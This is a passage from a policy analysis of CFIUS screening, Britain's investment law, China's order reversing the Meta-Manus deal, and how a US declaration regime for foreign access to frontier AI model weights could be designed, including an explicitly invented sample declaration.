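CFIUS calls a deal non-notified if it falls within the committee's jurisdiction but the parties did not file. Officials look for these deals in press reports, commercial databases, public tips, intelligence and referrals from other agencies. In 2025 they identified thousands of possible cases, examined 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested nine filings. In two more cases the parties filed after officials contacted them but before any formal request.

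The nine requests are a poor guide to how many risky deals go unreported, because officials chose which 90 cases to examine. They provide little evidence about the thousands of cases officials set aside and none about deals officials never came across. Requests may have fallen from 12 to nine because companies filed more of the deals that mattered, or because officials had less time to look. Requests followed about 15% of inquiries in 2025 and 16% in 2024, which fits the second explanation slightly better, but the numbers are too small to tell which is right.

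A better estimate of the share of risky foreign investments that the parties report voluntarily would require officials to examine a random sample of unreported deals, including ones that looked harmless. CFIUS has not published such a study, so the share remains unknown.

Searching for unreported foreign access to AI would be harder still. Investments leave traces in company registers, securities filings and merger databases, but a maintenance contract that lets a foreign engineer into a server room usually leaves no public record, and neither does sharing a password. The government could look for large data centres using satellite images or electricity data, but would still need someone to tell it whose model weights they held.

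### Cost, delay and secrecy

The most detailed criticism of CFIUS comes from Heifetz, a lawyer who represents companies before it, and Grotto, a former White House official. They divide its costs into three layers. Parties to thousands of deals pay lawyers to work out whether to file, parties to hundreds go through a review, and parties to dozens accept conditions or lose the deal. Heifetz and Grotto think the first layer probably costs the most in total, although it attracts the least attention because the companies in it never appear in the statistics.

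Some investors change their deals to avoid the question of whether CFIUS has jurisdiction. Heifetz and Grotto report that investors now commonly keep minority stakes below 10%, a threshold relevant to that question. For a start-up, this can mean raising less money or paying more for it. They drew on interviews with dozens of CFIUS lawyers and did not estimate the cost in dollars, so their evidence is more useful for identifying sources of expense than for measuring them. They also did not try to measure the security benefits. But the point about the first layer applies directly to AI. If a rule left developers unsure whether an encrypted backup or a visiting engineer counted as foreign access, they would pay for legal advice even on arrangements they did not have to report.

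On delay, Heifetz and Grotto argue that officials have an incentive to ask about remote risks, since nobody criticises them for asking too many questions. They want the Treasury, which chairs the committee, to appoint an "efficiency advocate" to cut duplicate questions and push for earlier decisions. The committee's defenders can reply that most deals already go through quickly. In a request for comments in the Federal Register (2026), the Treasury said that about 70% of deals over five years were cleared in the first phase and more than 90% were eventually approved. Kilcrease considers the system effective overall and attributes much of the strain to difficult cases and limited staff. She wants faster reviews for friendly investors so that officials can spend more time on dangerous deals and on finding unreported ones.

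In May 2025, the Treasury announced the Known Investor Program, under which foreign investors who file often would give CFIUS detailed information about themselves in advance, so that officials would not have to start again with each deal. Under the draft criteria, an investor must have filed with CFIUS on at least three separate deals in the past three years and expect to file on another within 12 months. The criteria exclude investors that CFIUS has notified of a material misstatement or a material breach of conditions in the past five years, or that are on any of several US government blacklists. Participants would also have to show that they are independent of countries the administration regards as adversaries.

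The Treasury has tried the questionnaire on a sample of frequent filers. In September 2026, Fitzgerald reported that the government expected to introduce the full programme in 2027 (*US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

Participation would not guarantee approval or a faster deadline. Heifetz and Grotto would go further and treat a recently approved investor's next deal as cleared after 30 days unless a senior official objected. They acknowledge that an investor who is harmless as the owner of a fashion company may not be harmless as the owner of a cybersecurity company. With frontier AI, the developer would be more likely than its foreign partners to file frequently. Officials could examine a developer's security practices once and reuse the results, but they would still have to check each new landlord or investor.

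Secrecy adds to the burden of screening, because the law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, with limited exceptions, and companies have almost no published decisions to learn from. Heifetz and Grotto recommend publishing anonymous versions of the committee's analyses of whether it had jurisdiction. The Treasury has also said it is considering telling the public more about the kinds of risk it finds. Without confidentiality, though, companies would be less willing to describe their technology and owners, because competitors could read the filings. Anonymous summaries would work less well for frontier AI, because there are only about five American developers and readers could often guess which one had filed.

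### Scope creep and conditions

Kilcrease also described a tendency to use CFIUS for problems that foreign investment only partly causes. Because the United States had no comprehensive data-privacy law, the committee had become "a tool of convenience" for protecting personal data, but only at companies that had foreign investors. It could scrutinize TikTok's Chinese ownership, for example, while TikTok's American competitors could still sell similar data abroad. She recommended privacy legislation and a stronger check by government lawyers on the committee's reach. The legal test for conditions is meant to limit this tendency, but it does little when no other law covers the problem, because other authorities are then inadequate by definition.

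A foreign-access regime could develop in the same way. If officials had no other legal power over a model's safety, they might use a developer's lease in another country to demand changes to the model. A competitor with an equally risky model but only American landlords would face no such demand.

Heifetz and Grotto also say that officials increasingly impose conditions to protect themselves from criticism, particularly when an investor has any link to China. They want senior officials to certify in writing that each set of conditions is necessary, and they want agreements to expire after five years unless renewed. The statistics don't show officials' motives, but Steptoe reports that the share of notices with conditions fell from 23% in 2022 to 9% in 2024 before rising to 12% in 2025, so any general growth in conditions had reversed by the time Heifetz and Grotto wrote.

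### Monitoring and penalties

When a deal is approved with conditions, agencies monitor the agreement for years afterwards. They read the company's reports, question security staff, commission outside audits and visit sites. *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the number of agreements had grown roughly fourfold in a decade, but that the committee still had no documented process for deciding when to act against violations. Officials said this had made it harder to respond to some of them. By mid-2025 the Treasury had carried out three of the GAO's five recommendations, including a review of old agreements every two years. The enforcement process was still a draft in April 2025.

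Site visits then fell from 79 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, inspectors would take almost six years to cover all 234 agreements if each visit covered one. However, the news service MLex (2026) points out that 2024 was exceptional and that the other four years in its comparison averaged 39 visits. It concludes that inspections have returned to their usual level after a Biden-era increase. The administration also wants to replace indefinite duties with conditions that companies can complete, such as selling a sensitive unit. CFIUS ended 23 agreements in 2025, compared with eight in 2021.

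Colin Costello, a lawyer who formerly represented the intelligence agencies on the committee, told MLex that companies report most violations themselves. This is an encouraging sign about those companies, but like the figures on non-notified deals, it covers only the violations that officials know about. Companies may also be more willing to report violations when they expect an inspection.

CFIUS rarely imposes fines. It had announced only two in nearly half a century before it imposed four in 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Issued Record-Setting 4 Penalties Last Year, Opened Other Probes* (2024). It imposed five in 2024. Its report for 2025 lists none, though Pillsbury cautions that this does not prove there were none. The committee formally found that parties had broken the mandatory filing rules in two cases, and it continued to receive voluntary disclosures from others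 who might have done so.

Companies' lawyers, by contrast, complain that monitoring is too burdensome. Many agreements require the company to hire an outside auditor whom CFIUS must approve. Heifetz and Grotto argue that a company cannot easily dismiss an overzealous auditor, because officials will ask why, so the auditor can keep expanding the work at the company's expense. This is compatible with GAO's findings, since a company can spend heavily on paperwork while the government lacks a clear procedure for dealing with a serious breach.

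### Britain's law on assets

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, which took full effect in January 2022, covers acquisitions of assets on their own as well as investments in businesses. This addresses a limit in CFIUS's jurisdiction that matters a great deal for model weights. The assets covered include ideas, information and techniques with economic value, and the Act names source code, algorithms and software as examples. It does not name model weights, but they fit the description easily.

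The Act combines compulsory and voluntary notification. A buyer must get approval before acquiring more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company working in one of 17 sensitive sectors, which the government defined in 2022 and which include AI. A deal completed without that approval is void. For asset purchases and most other deals, notification is voluntary, but ministers can call in a deal that worries them. They generally have five years from completion to do so, and must act within six months of learning about the deal. A company that does not notify can therefore expect the risk of a call-in to end eventually, which it cannot expect under CFIUS.

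The first deal that ministers blocked under the Act was a technology licence. The University of Manchester planned to let Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company, develop, make and sell products based on the university's designs for a vision sensor, a camera chip that processes images itself. In July 2022 the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, prohibited the transfer on the grounds that the technology had both civilian and military uses and might help build capabilities that threatened Britain. Export controls would have been the more natural tool for an equivalent American licence, since CFIUS would have had difficulty reviewing a deal in which the Chinese company was not buying any part of the university.

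The order was effective because ministers acted before the university had handed over the licensed designs, which left nothing to retrieve. It could not affect what the university's engineers had already published about the sensor in academic papers. This single case also does not show how many similar licences universities signed without notifying anyone.

The British approach would cover a developer that licenses its weights to a foreign company, but it is less certain to cover a data centre abroad that holds the weights. The Act's test is whether someone has gained a right or interest that lets them use an asset or control how others use it. A data centre landlord whose contract forbids its staff to access the weights has gained no such right, even if a technician could in practice copy them.

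### China's order to unwind the Manus deal

Regulators intervened in the Manus case after the buyer, Meta, had taken over. Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and coding. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) links the move to American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms. Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion on 29 December 2025.

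Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon after the announcement. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). In the spring of 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered the companies to reverse the deal. Although an American company had formally bought a Singaporean one, the Chinese government evidently gave more weight to where the technology and the people had come from.

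The companies could undo much of the acquisition. By 11 June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data and told staff to phase out the product (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, described an end to operational ties and the separation of technology the companies had begun to combine. The founders sought $1 billion towards buying the company back, and a week later Mullick (2026), in *Meta faces $2 billion buyback as China orders reversal*, reported that the original investors planned a $2 billion buyback. On 11 August, Manus announced its return to independence and told certain users that it would delete the data they had generated since Meta took over. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), in the state-owned China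 Daily, called the case "a rare unwinding" of a prominent international technology deal.

Officials can check records of shares, money, accounts and network connections, but they have no such record of what people learned. Meta had owned Manus for more than five months by the time reports of the data separation appeared, long enough for engineers to study a product's design and discuss what had worked and failed. An order can forbid them to use that knowledge, but officials would struggle to tell whether a later Meta product relied on it. Deletion is also hard to verify, because a company can show that it erased the copies it knows about but cannot easily prove that no others exist.

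The reversal also left Manus's earlier move from China in place. The company became independent again but stayed based in Singapore, and the order did not restore the Chinese offices or teams that Manus had closed a year before. Regulators prevented Meta from owning Manus, but if they also wanted to keep its expertise in China, they acted too late, because much of it had left before there was a sale to review.

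## What a declaration would contain

A declaration of foreign access to AI would have to specify who files, what triggers a filing, what it discloses, when it is due and which agency receives it. CFIUS can use standard short and long forms because a purchase has a buyer, a price and a closing date, but foreign access to AI can build up through leases, software updates and new staff. The US government has made these design choices in three proposals on related subjects, two from the Commerce Department in 2024 and one from the Treasury in October 2026. All three would make reporting compulsory, but a voluntary scheme would face most of the same drafting problems.

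### Three official drafts

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American companies renting out computing infrastructure verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), gives no compute figure for a "large" model and leaves the technical conditions to later rules.

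In September 2024, BIS proposed thresholds for reports from the developers themselves. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would require a company to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The company would also report acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training and a network faster than 300 gigabits per second between its machines. BIS planned a separate survey, with a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

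The Treasury's proposed rule covers American investments in companies connected to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia (*Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*, 2026). It would prohibit some deals and require investors to notify the Treasury of others. Wiseman and Tang (*US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026) reported that the rule would apply only above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases.

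| | BIS, January 2024 | BIS, September 2024 | Treasury, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | US cloud providers, who also pass on reports from foreign resellers | US developers and holders of large clusters | US investors, and American executives who direct deals at foreign companies |
| Trigger | A foreign person trains a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks | A run above 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second and 300 gigabits per second | An investment above $50,000 in a notifiable technology |
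| When | Within 15 days | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | Within 30 days of closing, under the rules now in force |
| Agency | Commerce | Commerce | Treasury |

Neither BIS proposal appears to have become a final rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, described the September proposal as not finalised in November 2024. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which contained the instruction to collect the reports. The legal power to collect them remains, because it comes from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. BIS had already used this power for a compulsory survey of developers in January 2024, so a president could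 revive the proposal with a new order. The customer-identification part of the January proposal is based on a separate order, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021.

The Treasury's proposal is still alive. Congress has required a final rule by 13 March 2027.

### Who files

The developer is the obvious party to file a declaration, because it decides where its weights go. But it may not know who else rents space in the data centre, or which subcontractors send technicians there. The data centre's operator knows who enters the building and how many chips it contains, but not necessarily which model they run. A chip seller knows what it shipped and to whom, but little about what happened to the chips afterwards.

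The Bureau of Industry and Security's January proposal made the cloud provider responsible for reporting. After commenters objected that foreign subsidiaries were outside the order's scope, the bureau proposed not to count them as American providers. The joint venture in the running example would therefore file nothing for its data centre, even though the venture is 60% American-owned. The developer would not appear in a report as a customer either, because it is American.

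Relying on cloud providers to report could also drive customers away, and some commenters warned BIS that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. Feldgoise and Dohmen's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* supported customer identification but recommended delaying the reports on AI training until allies adopted complementary rules. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) shared the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but considered the proposed methods ineffective. These objections apply less to a developer's declaration, since a developer that reports on its own cloud provider gives its customers no reason to leave.

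The number of companies covered also depends on who files. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in its September proposal, and that its cloud proposal would affect 25 to 1,837, depending on how many telecoms resellers also sell cloud services. It estimated that new filers under the September proposal would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies split that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

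The Treasury has tried a different approach that would reach foreign companies through their American staff. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), US executives at non-US companies would personally have to notify the Treasury of any notifiable deal they "knowingly" direct. A similar duty could apply to an American manager at a foreign data centre, but the company could avoid it by giving the job to someone who isn't American.

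A joint filing by the developer and the operator would collect more of what each knows. The developer would describe the model and the keys, and the operator would sign an annex on the building, chips and staff. CFIUS already takes joint filings from buyers and sellers. The developer's lease would have to require the operator to report later changes, such as the sale of a stake, because the developer might otherwise learn of them from the press.

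### What triggers a filing

In a voluntary scheme, the trigger defines which arrangements the government is willing to review. Computing power is a reasonable trigger for identifying who trains large models but a poor one for locating their weights. Reaching BIS's cluster threshold would take about 44,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, at their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. But two servers with eight B200s each have enough memory to run the two-terabyte model described earlier, and their combined speed is less than one two-thousandth of the threshold. A threshold low enough to catch those servers would also catch many universities and ordinary businesses.

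Compute thresholds also become outdated. In 2024, BIS wrote that the 10²⁶ figure exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The Treasury's current investment rules require notification for AI systems trained with more than 10²³ operations and prohibit investment above 10²⁵. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the October proposal would replace these tiers with a ban on investing in covered companies that develop any AI system. Rhodium Group attributes the change to a recognition that AI advances too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models.

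A flat rule is workable for investments in five countries, though it is broad even there. Rhodium Group reads it as covering industrial robots and drones. If the same rule triggered reporting of foreign access worldwide, it would cover every small model that a developer installs for a foreign hotel chain.

The trigger could instead be an arrangement that gives a foreign party powers beyond ordinary use of a model that is either unreleased or among the developer's most capable of the past year. This trigger would not need a new compute figure every year, but it would miss an older model that turned out to be unusually good at cyberattacks. Officials could add such models by name.

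The two departments also differ on how to identify who owns or controls a foreign company. BIS's January proposal defines a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over a customer or owns at least 25% of it. A form based on this definition might name an official but leave out a state fund that owns 40%, because the fund is not an individual. The Treasury's proposal would cover a company if a Chinese person or government body can direct its management through shares, "by contract, or otherwise". It would also consider where a company does most of its business, regardless of its formal headquarters. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury wants to avoid another case like that of the start-up Manus, where the department struggled to justify reviewing an American fund's investment after the company had moved to Singapore.

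The Treasury's definition, without its country limit, is the better basis for a foreign-access declaration. A minority owner that appoints the site manager under a side contract can matter more than a passive majority owner.

### When to file, and how often

A declaration of access may be out of date within months, even if the contract stays the same. The developer can replace the model on the servers in an afternoon, the landlord can switch maintenance companies, and an engineer with a password can resign. A single filing is better suited to a share purchase, because ownership doesn't change until someone sells the shares.

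BIS's January proposal made some changes to a training job reportable. If a cloud provider agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, and adjustments during training give it reason to believe the model will meet the technical conditions, it has 15 days to report the job. A foreign reseller has 15 days to report to its American provider, which must forward the report within 30 days of the transaction. Anyone who discovers a mistake in a filed report has 15 days to correct it.

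Under the September proposal, companies would file by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, listing activities planned for the following six months. BIS would then send questions, which the companies would have 30 days to answer. BIS could ask for clarification within seven days or return an incomplete answer for correction within 14. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

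Reporting on fixed dates can leave a new arrangement undisclosed for months. If a developer made an unplanned arrangement on 16 April, the first notification would be due 90 days later, on 15 July, and detailed answers might not arrive until mid-August. By the earlier calculation, someone could copy the weights in under half an hour. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) argued that important developments may take only days and that companies should report unexpected model behaviour within a week. He also wanted the first quarterly report to cover all relevant activity to date, because officials cannot judge a change without knowing what came before.

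Reporting every event would instead produce too many filings. Suppose a developer had 20 foreign sites and installed six new models a year at each one, while ten people a month joined or left each site's staff. It would have 120 model changes and 2,400 staff changes to report a year, or about ten filings every working day. A combined system could require a filing before the developer opens a site, installs a new model for the first time or gives a foreign party a key. It could also require one soon after the developer learns of a new owner or a suspected break-in. Everything else would go into a quarterly list.

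| System | What officials would learn | What they could miss | Filings a year in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-based | Each change soon after it happens | A pattern spread across many small changes | 2,520 |
| Periodic | The whole arrangement at four dates | Access that begins and ends between dates | 4 |
| Combined | Major changes promptly, the rest quarterly | Small changes for up to three months | About 13, with two new sites, one new owner and six new models |

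The count for the combined system assumes that one filing covers a new model at all 20 sites. A developer that installed the model at some sites before others would file more often. The developer would report staff changes in the quarterly list by number, role and nationality, and keep the names itself.

### A worked declaration

The declaration below is invented, including every name and number. It describes a joint-venture data centre like the one in the running example. The developer files it in January 2027, before sending any weights. The question about past break-ins covers the previous four years, as in BIS's January 2024 proposal, and the question about future changes covers the next six months, as in its September 2024 proposal.

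| Entry | The developer's answer (invented) | Could an agency check it independently? |
|---|---|---|
| Filer | Tarn AI, Inc., of Delaware, with an annex signed by the operator | Yes, in company registers |
| Owner of the site | Harbour Compute Ltd, registered in the host country. A US cloud company owns 60%. The host state's investment fund owns 40% and appoints two of five directors | Mostly. Public records may show the stakes and directors, but not private side agreements |
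| Location | One hall at a stated address, using about nine megawatts | Yes, from satellite images, electricity data or a visit |
| Chips | 4,096 Nvidia B200s, which the operator owns and leases to Tarn for three years | Partly. Sales and licence records show what the operator bought, but someone has to count what is there |
| Model | Tarn-4, with one trillion parameters, arriving on 3 February 2027. One encrypted copy in storage, and working copies on the chips | No. Officials would need Tarn's logs or access to the machines |
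| Who can open the weights | 14 Tarn engineers in the United States, including two Canadians and an Indian on work visas | Partly. Immigration records show their status, but not who has a key |
| Who can touch the machines | 22 technicians, of whom six work for an outside maintenance company | Partly. Officials could compare staff lists with entry records, but the operator keeps both |
| Powers the foreign parties gain | They hold the encrypted file and have physical access to the chips while the model runs. They have no right to copy, retrain or release it | Partly. The contract shows their rights, but not what a technician could do in practice |
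| Safeguards | Keys stay under Tarn's control. Two engineers must approve any transfer of the file. Server cabinets have alarms | No, unless officials test them on site |
| Unauthorised access in the past four years | None known | No, though intelligence or an employee might contradict it |
| Changes expected within six months | A successor model in June and 2,048 more chips in July | Partly. Officials could find the chip order, but not the plan for the model |

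An agency could check the building, the owners and most of the chip purchases without Tarn's help, but it would depend on Tarn or the operator for most information about the weights. A false declaration would therefore be easiest to make about the weights, which are also the asset officials would find hardest to recover.

The three drafts would have revealed little about this site. Its chips have a combined peak of about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 9% of BIS's cluster threshold. If Tarn had used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model, it would have had to notify BIS of the training run, and BIS would have had to ask about "ownership and possession of the model weights". Of all the questions in the drafts, that one comes closest to covering foreign access, but Tarn could reply that it owns and possesses the weights without mentioning a landlord that stores an encrypted copy. It would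 be better to ask for every site that holds the weights and everyone who can reach them there.

Chaudhry proposed several ways to verify such reports. Chipmakers would report large purchases, data centres would report the type and number of their chips, and BIS would compare both with the developers' filings. Later, features built into the chips could confirm their general location. These checks would make the chip entry in Tarn's declaration more reliable, though the registry would cover only chips inside the United States. They would not show whether someone had copied the model weights.

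His proposed confidential channel for employees to contact BIS is more useful for detecting foreign access to the weights. An engineer might know that a foreign contractor has a password that the declaration omits. But employees can report only what they notice, and six technicians from an outside company may not know that a US reporting channel exists.

A developer could also make later edits to its access log detectable by sending the agency a hash of the log each day. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and editing the file changes the code. If officials later asked for the log from 3 February, they could recompute the hash and compare it with the one they received that day to see whether anyone had edited the log since. They still would not know whether the log was complete when the developer hashed it.

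### Which agency receives it

BIS has the export-licence records needed to check the chip entries, and its officers already decide which foreigners may receive controlled technology. But it also punishes export violations, and its parent department issued the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, so a developer might hesitate to send BIS its most sensitive voluntary filing.

The Treasury knows more about foreign owners through its work on CFIUS. It also runs a notification system with an online portal for its outbound investment programme, though the caseload is small, with about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, or about five a month. The Treasury enforces the programme's rules as well. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation of the Outbound Investment* (2026) describes a $200,000 penalty that the Treasury issued against a company called Amidi in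 July and announced in October. Moving the declaration to the Treasury would therefore still leave it with an agency that issues fines.

Developers would probably find the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, the least threatening. Its staff could judge whether Tarn's safeguards make technical sense, but it is not their job to investigate a state fund's side agreements.

One agency should receive the declaration and consult the other two, because filing with all three would produce three versions of the same facts, which could soon differ. BIS is probably the best fit, because most of the entries concern chips, technology and people. The Treasury could check the owners, as it does for CFIUS.

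### Keeping the file from becoming a target list

If five developers each had 20 foreign sites, an intruder who obtained their declarations would have a list of 100 places that hold advanced weights, with a description of the guards and locks. A similar break-in happened in late 2024, when hackers whom the Treasury linked to the Chinese state got into its unclassified computers. CNN reported in January 2025 that they had reached the office that handles CFIUS reviews.

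BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register that the reports it wanted in September 2024 would be "extremely sensitive", and asked for advice on how to collect and store them. But under its draft, companies would have sent their quarterly notifications by email. The email would only have identified the planned activity, and companies would have sent the details later in a form that BIS would prescribe. The two steps are worth keeping, but with a secure portal instead of email.

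The simplest protection is to collect less information. The January 2024 proposal would have required the collection of payment details, such as credit card numbers, and the internet addresses and times of customer logins. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the effects on people who value the security of personal and commercial information, and ultimately on national security. Payment and login records can help expose a customer who lies about their identity, but they would add almost nothing to a declaration about a state fund that openly owns 40% of a data centre.

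Tarn's declaration could likewise leave out network diagrams, the location of the equipment that stores the keys, and the names of the 14 engineers, which Tarn would keep in its own files and show to officials in person. Confidentiality laws can stop an official from publishing the file but not a foreign intelligence service from stealing it, so the agency could store site addresses separately from the descriptions of their safeguards, linked only by a code number. An intruder would then have to break into two systems. The agency could also delete a site's safeguards entry once the developer had removed the weights from that site.

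Splitting up the information also makes it harder for officials to use. Suppose the maintenance company that supplies Tarn's six technicians also works at sites for two other developers. None of the three developers would know that the company works for the others, and an agency that kept each declaration sealed separately might not notice either. The names of owners and contractors should therefore stay in a part of the register that reviewers can search, even though an intruder could find them there too.

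## What a safe harbour protects

If Tarn AI, the invented developer in the sample declaration, files an accurate account of its data centre abroad, the government could offer it any of four protections:

- finality, meaning that the government will not review a cleared arrangement again;
- leniency, meaning a smaller penalty, or none, for a breach that the developer discloses;
- immunity from lawsuits by private parties, such as customers or business partners; and
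- confidentiality for what the developer filed.

Writers use "safe harbour" for all four, but a government can grant one without the others. Immunity also has two forms. Immunity for the act of filing would stop Tarn's landlord from suing over the declaration, even if the lease forbade Tarn to reveal details of the building. Immunity for harm would go much further, stopping a hospital from suing Tarn if criminals stole the weights and used them to attack the hospital.

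The most useful protection depends on the kind of foreign access.

| Foreign access | What the developer would need most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre with a foreign part-owner | Finality and confidentiality | The lease lasts for years, and the filing describes the site's security |
| Foreign employees who can open the weights | Leniency and confidentiality | The main legal risk is a licensing mistake, and staff change too often for one clearance to last |
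| A foreign customer that fine-tunes a model or rents a lot of compute | Leniency and immunity for filing | The customer may turn out to be a restricted party, or may object to the report |
| A foreign company that receives a copy of the weights | Finality before the transfer | The developer cannot reliably undo the transfer if officials change their minds |
| A foreign investor with a board observer | Finality | CFIUS already offers this if it has jurisdiction |

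### The CFIUS version

CFIUS mainly offers finality and confidentiality. Parties who file get finality only after a decision. Section 800.701 of the Treasury Department's *Final FIRRMA Regulations Part 800 Unofficial*, the 2020 text of the committee's main rules, lists three decisions that provide it: officials tell the parties in writing that the committee has concluded all action, officials tell them in writing that the deal is outside its jurisdiction, or the President announces a decision not to intervene. After that, the government may not use its investment-screening powers to block the deal or force a sale, unless an exception applies.

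Under two main exceptions in the U.S. Code, the committee can reopen a cleared deal if a party gave it false or misleading material information, or left out material information or documents. The statute doesn't require proof of intent to deceive. Under the regulations, however, officials will generally overlook minor errors about financial or commercial matters that have no bearing on national security. If Tarn's landlord were a US business under review, a small mistake in the rent would probably not matter, but leaving out a state fund's right to appoint directors probably would.

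The other exception applies when a party breaks the conditions of its clearance. The agency monitoring the conditions must certify that the breach is material, and the committee must find that no other adequate and appropriate remedy exists. That finding is hard to make because the committee can also impose a fine, negotiate a repair plan, seek a court order, or make the party file its later deals for up to five years. Only officials at the level of under secretary or above can order a reopening. CFIUS also lists a material misstatement to the agencies that monitor conditions as a ground for a new review.

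Neither exception covers a deal that becomes more dangerous after clearance, or one that officials misjudged. If the committee had cleared a foreign stake in a small AI laboratory in 2020, it could not reopen the case just because the laboratory now trains frontier models. It could still review new rights for the same investor, because the statute treats a change in rights as a separate transaction if the change could give the investor control or a more active role.

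The finality of a CFIUS clearance also restricts only the government's powers under the investment-screening statute. The Commerce Department issued its June 2026 directive to Anthropic under export-control law, so a clearance would not have prevented it. A safe harbour for foreign access would have to name every agency and power it binds. Otherwise, one agency could order Tarn to shut down after another had cleared it.

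Finality is most valuable to a party that still has something to lose. Floyd (2025) points out in *Take the Money and Run* that an American company selling all its assets has little reason to seek clearance, because the foreign buyer bears most of the risk of later action. This weak incentive would matter less for a data centre, because Tarn would still own the weights.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) offers no fixed discount to companies that report their own violations, but it does consider whether they reported and how promptly, according to the Treasury Department's *CFIUS Enforcement*. In 2024, it fined one party $1.25 million, the maximum at the time, for five material misstatements that included forged documents and signatures. A rule adopted later that year substantially raised the maximum penalties. The rule also extended them to some misstatements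 made outside a review, as NYU's *The CFIUS Colossus* explains.

The filing and the fact that the parties filed are both confidential. They remain so even if the parties withdraw or the committee finds that it has no jurisdiction, and officials who leak a filing can face fines or imprisonment. But the government may share the information with Congress, use it in legal proceedings, and pass it to other US agencies or allied governments when national security requires. Sharing with allied governments would be awkward for Tarn, because if the US government gave the declaration to the host government, a part-owner of the site might learn what Tarn had said about it. A foreign-access law could bar sharing with a government that has a stake in the arrangement.

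### Disclosing export violations

A company that discovers it has broken export rules can report itself to BIS, which imposes civil penalties, and to the Justice Department, which prosecutes crimes. Both have policies that offer leniency for self-reporting, but a company cannot use them to get an arrangement approved in advance.

BIS rewards disclosure, and since 16 September 2024 its rules have also treated failure to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024). BIS had announced this policy in a 2023 memorandum. At that time, the agency had seen no material change in the number of disclosures since it introduced faster handling of minor cases in June 2022, as Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self Disclosure Policy* reported. That comparison covers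 less than a year and doesn't show whether companies began to report more serious violations.

The published results suggest that most disclosures end without a fine. Winston & Strawn's *New Export Control Enforcement Guidance from BIS* cites 2016 guidance in which the agency said that fewer than 3% of disclosures had historically led to a civil penalty. This figure is old and doesn't separate clerical errors from serious breaches. Advanced technology may get harsher treatment. The company Exyte disclosed a violation and still paid $1.5 million, though the legal maximum was over $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke concludes that BIS will fine companies that disclose if the case involves a priority such as semiconductors, especially if their compliance was weak. A frontier developer would have to assume that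 its chips and weights were priorities too. The firm also warns that a tougher approach could lead companies to deal with violations privately.

*Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?* (Long, 2026) lists four BIS penalties. GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 and Teledyne FLIR paid $1 million after voluntarily disclosing their conduct. Applied Materials paid about $252 million and Seagate about $300 million, and neither had disclosed. Long notes that the severity of the conduct also differed, so the figures cannot show how much disclosure reduced the penalties.

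The Justice Department's terms became more generous in March 2026, when it adopted its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy. This replaced the National Security Division's 2024 policy, as Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026) explain in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*. Under the old policy, a company that disclosed, cooperated and repaired the problem could expect a non-prosecution agreement with no criminal fine. The expected result is now a declination, a decision not to prosecute, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*. The new policy also requires that no aggravating circumstances warrant prosecution.

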